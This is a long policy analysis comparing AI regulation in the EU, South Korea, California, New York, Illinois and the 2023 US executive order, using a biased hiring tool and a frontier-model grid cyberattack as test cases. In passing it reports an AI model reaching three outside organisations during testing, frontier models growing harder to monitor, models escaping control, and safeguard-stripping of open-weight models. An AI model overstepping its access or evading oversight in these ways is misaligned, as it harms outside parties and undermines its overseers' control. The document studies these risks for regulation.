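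A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. As chips improve and budgets grow, more models cross it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models (plausibly 10 to 80) would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

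### Company size

Revenue is easier to verify because companies already keep accounts. California combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the threshold by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary.

A revenue threshold can miss a laboratory that spends billions of its investors' dollars before it sells much. California's threshold also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 would not take on the heavier duties until January 2028, even if it released a frontier model in the meantime. It would still have the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer. The federal draft, by contrast, would entirely exempt a developer with revenue of $50 million or less. A fixed revenue threshold also gradually covers more companies as inflation and growth raise their revenue.

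Size can also be measured by the number of users. South Korea requires foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative if they meet any one of certain thresholds, including a million average daily users in the country. A user threshold suits companion chatbots, which can reach many people while earning little.

### Type of use

A use threshold depends on what somebody does with a system. Curl and Rozenshtein's examples are an Illinois law on discriminatory AI in hiring and California's rules on automated employment systems. An official looks at the vendor's marketing, its contracts and the decisions the system influences, and doesn't need to know how many operations went into training the system.

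Vendors can try to avoid the duties by calling a ranking tool "search software", or by forbidding its use for hiring in the terms of use while selling it to recruiters. Employers can have a person approve every ranking without reading it, but that works only if the law exempts decisions that involve a human. Such an exemption can greatly narrow what a law covers. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes the country's "high-impact" category as fully automated systems in critical sectors, and reports that in January 2026 the government knew of no domestic service that qualified.

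A list of regulated uses stays current for old activities such as hiring, but not for new products. Colorado's Act, for example, covers decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, which companion chatbots don't make. Legislators have to notice each new use and add it, which is partly why there were five major federal chatbot proposals by mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

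### Measured capability

A threshold based on a model's capabilities tracks the danger most closely. In case B, the danger depends on whether the model can break into a network, regardless of how much computing went into it. The EU's AI Act treats a model as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. California instead requires large frontier developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and publish their approach.

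A developer that sets its own capability threshold can set it too high, choose easy tests, or give its testers too little time to find what the model can do. A capability threshold also can't trigger duties before training, because there is no model to test yet.

A fixed benchmark eventually becomes so easy that it no longer distinguishes one model from another. The EU's threshold instead rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that could attack a power grid in 2026 might no longer count as one of the most advanced in 2029, even though it could attack an unpatched grid just as well. The European Commission says that the models in the category may change partly because society adapts. That is a good reason to drop a model only if grid operators have patched their systems. For case B, a fixed danger level, such as the ability to take over a defined practice network, is safer than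 a ranking against other models.

### Four systems and the tests they escape

Consider four systems, with invented figures except where noted:

- A hiring classifier has a million parameters. It learned from 100,000 old applications, going through each ten times, which took roughly 6 × 10¹² operations. That is more than a trillion times below the EU's line. Its vendor earns $20 million a year.
- A companion chatbot runs on a model with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training, or 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The company that makes both earns $60 million.
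- A frontier model has used 3 × 10²⁶ operations and is still in the laboratory. Its developer earns $5 billion.
- An open-weight model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. An anonymous user then strips out its safeguards for a few hundred dollars.

| System | Training compute | Company size ($500 million) | Type of use | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
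| Hiring classifier | Escapes | Vendor escapes; a large employer may not | Caught | Escapes, because bias is not a dangerous ability |
| Companion chatbot | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes unless the list includes companion chatbots | Escapes tests for cyberattacks or weapons |
| Frontier model in the laboratory | Caught | Caught | Escapes | Caught if testers bring out the ability |
| Modified open-weight model | Original caught in the EU only; modifier escapes | Modifier escapes | Escapes | Caught only if somebody tests the altered copy |

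A compute threshold alone would not protect the women in case A or the chatbot's users. Lowering it wouldn't help, because a threshold low enough to cover the classifier would also cover almost every program that learns from data. A use threshold alone would apply too late in case B, because a model inside a laboratory is not yet ranking applicants or approving loans. The EU therefore uses a different test for each of its two tiers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

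Even a compute test misses risks inside the laboratory if the duties begin only at release. California's definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who has started to train a frontier model. The EU's duties fall on developers that place a model on the market, but Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models they never release may still be covered. The Commission's guidelines count internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

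Modified models are the hardest for thresholds to cover. The Commission treats someone who alters a model as its new developer if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the change must use more than a third of the original training compute. The MIT researchers who removed a Meta model's safeguards spent only about 0.004% of the estimated cost of training the original. Removing safeguards could still count as a significant change in risk, even though it would fall below the compute threshold.

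### The veto of SB 1047

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models, and the companies that supplied their computing power, to safeguard against catastrophic harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to a threshold based on a model's cost and the number of computations needed to develop it. He wrote that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them.

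Newsom did accept that California should act before a catastrophe, and he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous month. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored SB 1047, called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*.

A better reply to the point about basic functions is that the same model may summarise a recruiter's emails and write an exploit for the gang in case B. Its developer has no separate, dangerous model to put safeguards in. And a model that escapes during training has no context of use to examine.

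Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous, but that is a reason to add another test without exempting large models. The legislature conceded a similar point in SB 53, which finds that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047 and, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, called it a blueprint for other states. SB 53 has a compute threshold but no test based on use. Its duties are mostly about transparency, so he may have objected more to the burden of SB 1047's duties than to how it selected models.

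### Computing after pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. When legislators chose their computing thresholds, pretraining used most of the computing and largely determined what a model could do. Caputo argues that thresholds based on this pattern become less effective as developers improve models in other ways, above all through "reasoning" systems that do more computing while they answer.

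Legal thresholds now count some of the computing done between pretraining and release. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European Commission generally counts all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. Under this approach, if a developer has a model write 100 practice solutions and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts, unless the data is public.

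One major exception is distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one. The Commission doesn't count the computing that trained the large model toward the smaller model's total. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a large model, doesn't release it, and sells a smaller model distilled from it. The smaller model took 5 × 10²⁴ operations, including those the large model used to generate its training material. It falls below the EU's threshold, even if it has learned much of what the large model can do.

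The training figure doesn't include computing at the time of use. A user who lets a model reason for a million tokens instead of a thousand uses roughly 1,000 times as much computing on the answer, but the training figure stays the same. The same figure can therefore cover a wide range of abilities, depending on how much the user will pay, and a criminal group attacking a power grid may pay a lot. Reasoning also makes enforcement harder, because Epoch AI can't use its test-score method on models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3.

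In early 2025, when Caputo was writing, reports suggested that further pretraining was bringing smaller gains, though he acknowledged that experts disagreed. If scaling continues, compute thresholds will keep more of their value. If it stalls, he expects many more companies could reach the frontier, and regulators could no longer watch just a few large ones.

### Repairing the thresholds

The simplest fix is to update the number. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review was among the Commission's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The figure was still 10²⁵ in the Act's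 text of 27 July. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to enact them.

Counting the computing used to train the original model would help with distillation, though a developer that distills another company's model may not know how much was used. Computing at the time of use is harder to include because it depends on future customers. A regulator could instead test the model with a generous budget for each task, matched to what a serious attacker might spend.

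Caputo suggests watching other inputs. For example, developers that train on particularly sensitive data might have to report it and submit to tests, and models specialised for biological research could face stricter rules. This would cover some of the small, specialised models that worried Newsom. Caputo recognises that it would do less about general-purpose models that learn from synthetic data.

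Legislators can also combine tests, requiring a model to meet all of them ("and") or any one of them ("or"). South Korea uses "and", so a model must pass 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and meet the other conditions. This spares harmless large models but exempts every smaller one. The EU uses "or", since the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists factors such as the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data. For catastrophic risks, "or" is safer, provided that the regulator has enough staff to find dangerous models below the compute threshold.

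A bigger change would be to set the threshold on companies rather than models. California does this only in part, because its revenue test applies to companies that have already met the compute test. A full version would cover any company that spent more than, say, $1 billion a year on developing AI. The company's duties would then extend to teacher models, reasoning systems and internal experiments, and it couldn't avoid them by keeping each model just below a threshold. A spending test would also cover well-funded laboratories with few sales. Companies would still need capability tests to decide which models required the strictest safeguards. Otherwise they would have to apply those safeguards to every model, even a spelling checker.

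A company threshold would not cover a small team that built a dangerous model cheaply, so the regulator would still need the power to designate individual models. The threshold would also not cover an anonymous user who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, so protection in that case still depends on what the original developer does before publishing the weights.

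## Covering both in a single instrument: the European Union, South Korea and the 2023 US order

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the fullest attempt so far to cover present harms and catastrophic risks in one law. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act for the first time. It changed what some layers require and, more importantly, when they start.

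### The layers of the EU's AI Act

| Layer | Who owes what | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Nobody may sell or use AI for certain purposes, such as social scoring | February 2025; sexual deepfake tools from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems | Developers reduce risks, check data for bias and keep records; deployers supervise the system and keep its logs | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
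| Transparency | Developers make chatbots identify themselves as AI and mark synthetic media; deployers label deepfakes | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on sale |
| General-purpose models | Developers document their models, inform companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training material | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Models with systemic risk | Developers also test the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

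By the Commission's count, the Act bans nine practices. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building face-recognition databases from images scraped indiscriminately off the internet. The bans apply to both sellers and users. The maximum fine for violating them is 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, compared with 3% for most other breaches.

In case A, the hiring tool is a high-risk system because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. Most duties fall on the vendor, which counts as the tool's developer. The vendor must examine the training data for bias, write instructions for employers, design the tool so a person can supervise it, and monitor its performance after the sale. It can certify its own compliance, because biometrics is the only listed use that may need an outside assessor.

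The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants about the tool and warn the vendor of any risks it notices. An applicant rejected with the tool's help can ask the employer to explain what part the tool played.

Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city council that bought the tool in case A would therefore have to do an assessment, but a supermarket chain that bought it would not. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

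Case B falls mainly under the last layer, which binds the developer of the frontier model. The layer for general-purpose models connects the two cases because it entitles the hiring tool's vendor to information about the abilities and limits of the model it rents. But it doesn't require that model's developer to test for bias.

The EU AI Act places no requirements on chip makers or cloud suppliers, so it doesn't oblige anyone to report a suspicious computing job. It also places none on grid operators that don't use AI, although EU cybersecurity law covers them separately.

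### When a deployer takes on a developer's duties

A deployer becomes the legal developer of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk.

If the employer in case A had asked a general chatbot, instead of the vendor, to rank the applications, that use would probably have turned the chatbot into a high-risk system. The employer would then have to meet every requirement that the vendor must meet in case A, including the checks on training data that the employer has never seen.

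The amendments partly address this problem. The chatbot's original developer must cooperate with the new one, provide technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. National authorities can fine it if it refuses. But the developer owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, which would leave the employer with duties it could not fulfil.

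A vendor that openly builds on another company's model is in a better position, because the two companies must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply. The developer of a general-purpose model has this duty even if it gives the model away under an open-source licence.

### How the Code of Practice selects risks

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks but doesn't say what those risks are. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, lists them. Independent experts drafted the Code, with comments from developers and civil society. It is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

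The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the final Code, sets out how a developer should select the risks:

1. The developer lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
2. It examines the nature and sources of each risk. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.
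3. It keeps the risks that it judges to be systemic.
4. It adds four risks whatever it found in the earlier steps: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

For every risk on the final list, the developer must write scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. For the four fixed risks, it must also define measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, it can use different criteria if such levels aren't suitable.

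In case B, the developer must assess the model's ability to attack networks or escape control. The same developer might also notice that its model rates women's job applications below men's. The Code gives non-discrimination as an example to draw on when listing possible risks. But if much weaker models show the same bias, the developer can conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and drop it at the third step.

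### The dispute over discrimination

Discrimination ranked higher when drafting began. Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice* lists six types of systemic risk in the November 2024 first draft, including large-scale illegal discrimination. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* divided risks into "selected" risks and "additional risks for consideration". By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination and privacy were in the optional group.

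The Code's final text gives non-discrimination and privacy more weight than the third draft did. Developers "will draw upon" these examples when they compile their lists of risks, and the Code names discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk. But only the four fixed risks are certain to get a full assessment.

In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, objected to the change. It pointed out that the Act's explanation of systemic risk mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. In CDT's view, the drafters had read the Act too narrowly by requiring that the risk come from advanced capabilities.

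The experts who chaired the drafting defended a narrow scope in their statement on the final chapter. They said the core of the Act's definition is that a risk is specific to frontier capabilities, and they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Hiring software was biased long before frontier models existed, and a bias test on a general-purpose model can't replace a test of the finished tool.

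The chairs' reading fits the wording better, because the definition begins with a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. But the definition also mentions the models' reach and their effects on fundamental rights, and CDT has a point about the harm. If 300 employers buy tools built on the same model and one tool marks a woman down for her writing style, the others may rank her just as low. An older classifier used by a single company could not shut her out of so many jobs.

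The narrow reading is also easier to defend if another layer deals with discrimination. When the chairs finished the Code in July 2025, the high-risk duties on hiring tools were due to start about a year later. The EU has since postponed them, so the layer meant to make up for the Code's priorities will not be in place until the end of 2027.

One way to settle the dispute would be to leave discrimination off the list of systemic risks and require every developer of a widely used general-purpose model to run standard bias tests and share the results with vendors. This requirement would fit the layer for general-purpose models, and the developer would not have to argue that a familiar harm is a frontier risk.

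### The 2026 amendments

The amendments postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, were postponed by a year, to August 2028. Parliament and Council mainly cited delays in the technical standards that developers need and in setting up many of the national authorities that would supervise them. They believed that starting on time would have raised costs too much.

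The amendments postponed whole sections of the Act, including duties that need no technical standard, such as an employer's duty to tell job applicants that software ranked them. The official reasons therefore justify a narrower delay than the one the EU adopted.

A system on the market before the new date will have to meet the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A vendor could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and still sell the same version to new private employers in 2031 without meeting the duties. It isn't clear whether retraining the tool on newer hiring decisions would count as a significant change.

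#### The ban on sexual deepfake tools

The amendments also added a present harm to the strictest layer. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create realistic sexual images, videos or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban divides responsibility between developers and deployers:

- A developer breaks the law if it sells a system for this purpose. It also breaks the law if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.
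- A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system in order to create the material.

This gives the developer of a general image generator a reason to filter training data, block requests and respond to reports of misuse. The developer doesn't have to prevent every misuse, because the ban excludes output that requires significant technical modification of the system. If someone else retrains an open model to remove its safeguards, that person would therefore be responsible for the result, and the original developer probably would not.

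#### Bias testing and supervision

Some of the other changes could help victims of discrimination. Developers and deployers of any AI system may now process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. EU law doesn't treat a person's sex as sensitive data, so the new permission matters less in case A than it would for a tool that disadvantaged an ethnic minority. The amendments don't require anyone to test for bias.

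They also widened the role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It now also supervises most AI systems built on a model by the model's own developer or another firm in the same group, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If a frontier developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office could examine both the model and the tool. But in case A the vendor rents the model from another company, so a national authority supervises the tool while the AI Office supervises the model. The bias could arise in either, and the two authorities will have to share what they find.

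Critics disagree about what was wrong with the original law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments allowed more time without fixing this. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes, reports that large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time, while some civil society groups saw the changes as a retreat from hard-won rights. Both complaints can be justified, because a delay keeps an overly demanding rule in place and leaves people unprotected until it applies.

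### Frontier duties became enforceable first

The Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. Most high-risk duties were due to take effect the same day but did not. A frontier developer can therefore face a fine for a poor assessment of cyberattack risks 16 months before the vendor in case A has to check its data for bias.

The main cause of this seems to be administrative, although it might look like a victory for people who worry about catastrophe. To enforce the frontier duties, the EU needed one office, a code, and the cooperation of perhaps a dozen companies. The high-risk duties need technical standards, authorities in 27 countries, and changes at thousands of vendors and employers. Rules on how AI is used will probably take longer to set up in other countries too, unless legislators prepare the standards and authorities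 before they set a start date.

The order does not support the distraction argument very well either. There is little sign that fear of frontier models took staff or attention away from hiring tools, and the pressure for delay came largely from businesses that wanted lighter burdens. The sexual deepfake ban shows that legislators could still act quickly on a present harm when the victims were easy to identify and the technical rule was fairly simple, neither of which is true of bias in hiring.

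In the meantime, the women in case A can still sue under discrimination law, and data-protection law limits some fully automated decisions. But they will have to make their case without the bias checks, logs and instructions that the Act will eventually require.

### The first enforcement

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. In August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. High-profile incidents had occurred at several laboratories shortly before, including OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and one in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

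The Commission took a sharper tone in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission did have the power to recall a model, but "fully enforced" was an exaggeration because the duties on hiring, lending and education were still more than a year away.

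In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the companies had volunteered documents that the office found insufficient. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

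*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of the two companies could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, and that they could face fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The Commission said on the record only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

#### The research exemption

The companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before the model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc reports that legal experts questioned the Act's reach for this reason, while people familiar with the Commission's plans thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

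The Commission has a reasonable argument, because the Act's article on systemic risk covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Developers that sign the Code also accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The companies could answer that this duty applies only to models that are on the market or about to enter it, not to laboratory experiments.

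The outcome matters for case B because, if the companies' reading prevails, the EU's most demanding layer might not cover an attack that begins in a developer's own test environment but does damage outside it. The EU could close this gap by stating that the exemption ends when a model reaches someone else's systems, but the harm may have started by then. A better amendment would require developers to contain dangerous models during tests, whether or not they intend to sell them.

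#### Calls for full enforcement

Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, whose supporters include two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The groups want the Commission to go beyond asking questions and, if necessary, use all its powers, from testing models itself to imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also note that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results.

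Such checks need staff. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter recommended in 2025 that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people and the whole team working on the Act to 200. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring, because Britain's AI Security Institute had recruited leading experts that way. The 2026 amendments require the AI Office to have adequate resources but don't set a number of staff.

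According to Uuk's summary, the letter concerns frontier rules and doesn't ask the EU to bring forward the duties on high-risk uses. A call for "full enforcement" of a combined law can therefore apply to only one half of it.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also covers both kinds of harm, but it has fewer layers and much weaker penalties. It bans no uses of AI, and much of it promotes the country's AI industry. Its main duties concern transparency, high-impact uses and very large models.

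Companies that offer high-impact or generative AI must tell users about it in advance and label generated content. High-impact AI includes systems for energy, health care, hiring and loans. Companies that provide such systems must plan how to manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records. Developers of models that exceed a compute threshold and meet two further conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. They must also monitor safety incidents and report the results of this work to the science ministry.

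In case A, the duties would fall mainly on the vendor. The Korean Act defines a user as someone who receives an AI product or service, so an employer that buys a hiring tool for its own recruitment seems to be a user and not to have a deployer's duties. The rejected applicants count as "affected persons", but the Act gives them little they can enforce. The tool might not even qualify as high-impact if a recruiter makes the final decision, because the government has described the category as covering fully automated systems.

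In case B, the Korean duties look more like the EU's, but the penalties for ignoring them are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and a company that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem. For a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $150 million, 7,500 times as much.

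The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. This gives companies time to learn the rules and officials time to write guidance before anyone is punished, but it also means the Act's first year will produce little evidence about whether its penalties change behaviour. Unlike the EU, Korea managed to start both halves of its law on the same day, partly because it required much less of everyone.

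### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It was the US government's broadest attempt to address both kinds of harm together, and it relied on powers that Congress had already granted.

For frontier models, the order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers of the largest models had to report their training plans, their protections for model weights, and their red-teaming results to the Commerce Department. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. The order also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The order therefore covered computing suppliers, which the EU's Act does not.

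The order addressed present harms mostly by instructing federal agencies. The attorney general was to coordinate enforcement of civil-rights laws against AI-related discrimination. The Labor Department had to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when using AI to hire, and the housing department had to do the same for tenant screening. Other parts dealt with the government's own use of AI, including its effects on people's rights.

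The order's two halves had unequal force. A frontier developer in case B had to submit its test results, while an employer in case A received at most guidance on a law that already bound it, and the vendor had no new duty to test its tool. Biden could do little more on his own, because new duties for private employers generally require an act of Congress.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring developers to report regularly, but had not finished it. Civil-rights statutes remained in force because they did not depend on the order.

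The order's short life is mainly evidence against governing by executive order, since a president can easily cancel a predecessor's order. But its breadth may also have drawn more opposition. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it because it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. The second complaint applies much more to the civil-rights measures than to the reports on frontier models, but the repeal ended both.

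### What one instrument makes easier and harder

A single law is most useful for duties that cross from one layer to another. The vendor in case A needs information that only the model's developer has, and the EU can require the developer to provide it because the same Act binds both companies. A law that covered only hiring would first have to extend to the developer, which may never have considered recruitment. Colorado's new Act shows the difficulty, since it may not cover the supplier of a general-purpose model. The EU's loophole for developers that forbid high-risk uses weakens the advantage of a single law, but legislators could close it without changing the rest of the Act.

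The EU's experience also supports the claim by Arbel and colleagues that lawmakers can extend an early law as new threats appear. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the national governments added those rules during the negotiations. The later ban on sexual deepfake tools could rely on existing definitions, authorities and fines.

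Yet the law that added this ban also postponed the high-risk duties. At the final vote, a member of parliament who wanted the ban but opposed the delay had to accept both or reject both. If the delay had been in a separate law, its supporters would have needed to win a majority without the popular ban attached, though they might have done so anyway.

A combined law can also hide uneven enforcement, because a government can point to a law on both discrimination and loss of control while enforcing only one half. Legislators can make this harder by giving each half its own budget and requiring separate published statistics on inspections, complaints and fines. They can also bring the simplest duties into force at once, such as notifying applicants and keeping logs, and delay only those that depend on technical standards until the standards are ready.

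## Covering both through several laws: US states, Congress and China

The United States has no general AI statute. Its rules on AI come from state laws and older federal laws, and Congress is debating how much state law to override. Separate laws can still cover both present harms and catastrophic risks, but nobody is responsible for checking that they fit together.

### California's separate laws

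California passed its AI laws one problem at a time, and its agencies added regulations. Together, these laws and regulations cover most stages from training data to use.

| Rule | Stage | Who must act | Harm | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | Data | Developers of generative AI | Mostly loss of privacy and unlicensed use of copyrighted work | Publish a summary of the training data |
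| SB 53 | Training, testing, internal use and release | Frontier developers | Catastrophic risk | Publish safety frameworks and model reports; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers |
| SB 942 | Release | Companies whose generative AI has more than a million monthly users | Deception and fraud | Mark AI-generated images, video and audio; offer a free tool that detects the marks |
| SB 243 | Use | Operators of companion chatbots | Psychological injury | Tell users that the chatbot is AI; have a protocol for suicidal users; protect minors |
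| Civil-rights and privacy regulations | Use | Employers | Discrimination and unexplained decisions | Keep records; from 2027, notify applicants and explain automated decisions |

SB 243, in force since January 2026, responds most directly to the deaths behind the chatbot lawsuits. An operator can't offer a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm and to refer users to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas under SB 53 only the attorney general can seek penalties from a frontier developer.

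In case A, the biased hiring tool, most of the duties fall on the employer. California's civil-rights regulations confirm that discrimination law applies when software helps make a decision, and require employers to keep the records for four years. A vendor that screens applicants for an employer may be liable as its agent. From January 2027, the privacy regulations will also require notices and explanations, but only where a tool replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. An employer whose recruiters actually review the rankings will be exempt from these requirements.

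The developer of the general-purpose model behind the tool has far fewer duties. Under AB 2013, developers of every size must publish only a high-level description of their training data. The vendor might learn from this description that the model was trained on personal web pages, but not that it favours confident writing. None of these laws requires the model's developer to test for bias or to answer the vendor's questions.

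In case B, the cyberattack on a power grid, SB 53 covers the frontier developer and hardly anyone else. It places no duties on a company that builds a coding assistant on a rented model, or on suppliers of computing power, which the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered. The grid operator has duties under federal reliability standards, which set cybersecurity rules for the main US grids.

California's labelling law is itself layered. Since August 2026, large generative AI companies have had to mark what their systems produce. From January 2027, websites that host models may not knowingly offer models that omit these marks, and large online platforms must detect the marks and show them to users. Camera makers will have duties from 2028. These safeguards depend heavily on each other because a platform can't display a mark that was never there, so a fraudster who runs a model at home that doesn't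 mark its output avoids all of them.

The laws also send information to different offices. Suppose users find a prompt that disables the safeguards in a popular general-purpose model. A teenager uses it on a companion chatbot built on that model, and a gang uses it to prepare an attack. The developer may have to report the attack to the Office of Emergency Services. The chatbot's operator will report on its suicide protocol to the Office of Suicide Prevention each year from July 2027. The emergency office may share its reports with other agencies but doesn't have to, so it's possible that nobody will notice the two cases have the same cause.

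### New York, Illinois and Colorado

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on regulating frontier models through published safety frameworks, and the state laws on these models look similar. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026. It was still awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum compared the laws in June. By July, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) counted it among the existing state laws, though it had not yet taken effect.

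The states differ most on what happens after an accident. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours. A developer reporting in all three states will probably prepare one report for the earliest deadline, so a strict state can speed up reporting to the others. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, three times California's maximum.

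Only Illinois requires an independent audit. Bullock considers the provision well designed but doubts that the state can make it work. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for frontier models, and gives no agency explicit power to write better ones. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing developers the least trouble, with only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit to discourage developers from hiring a lenient one.

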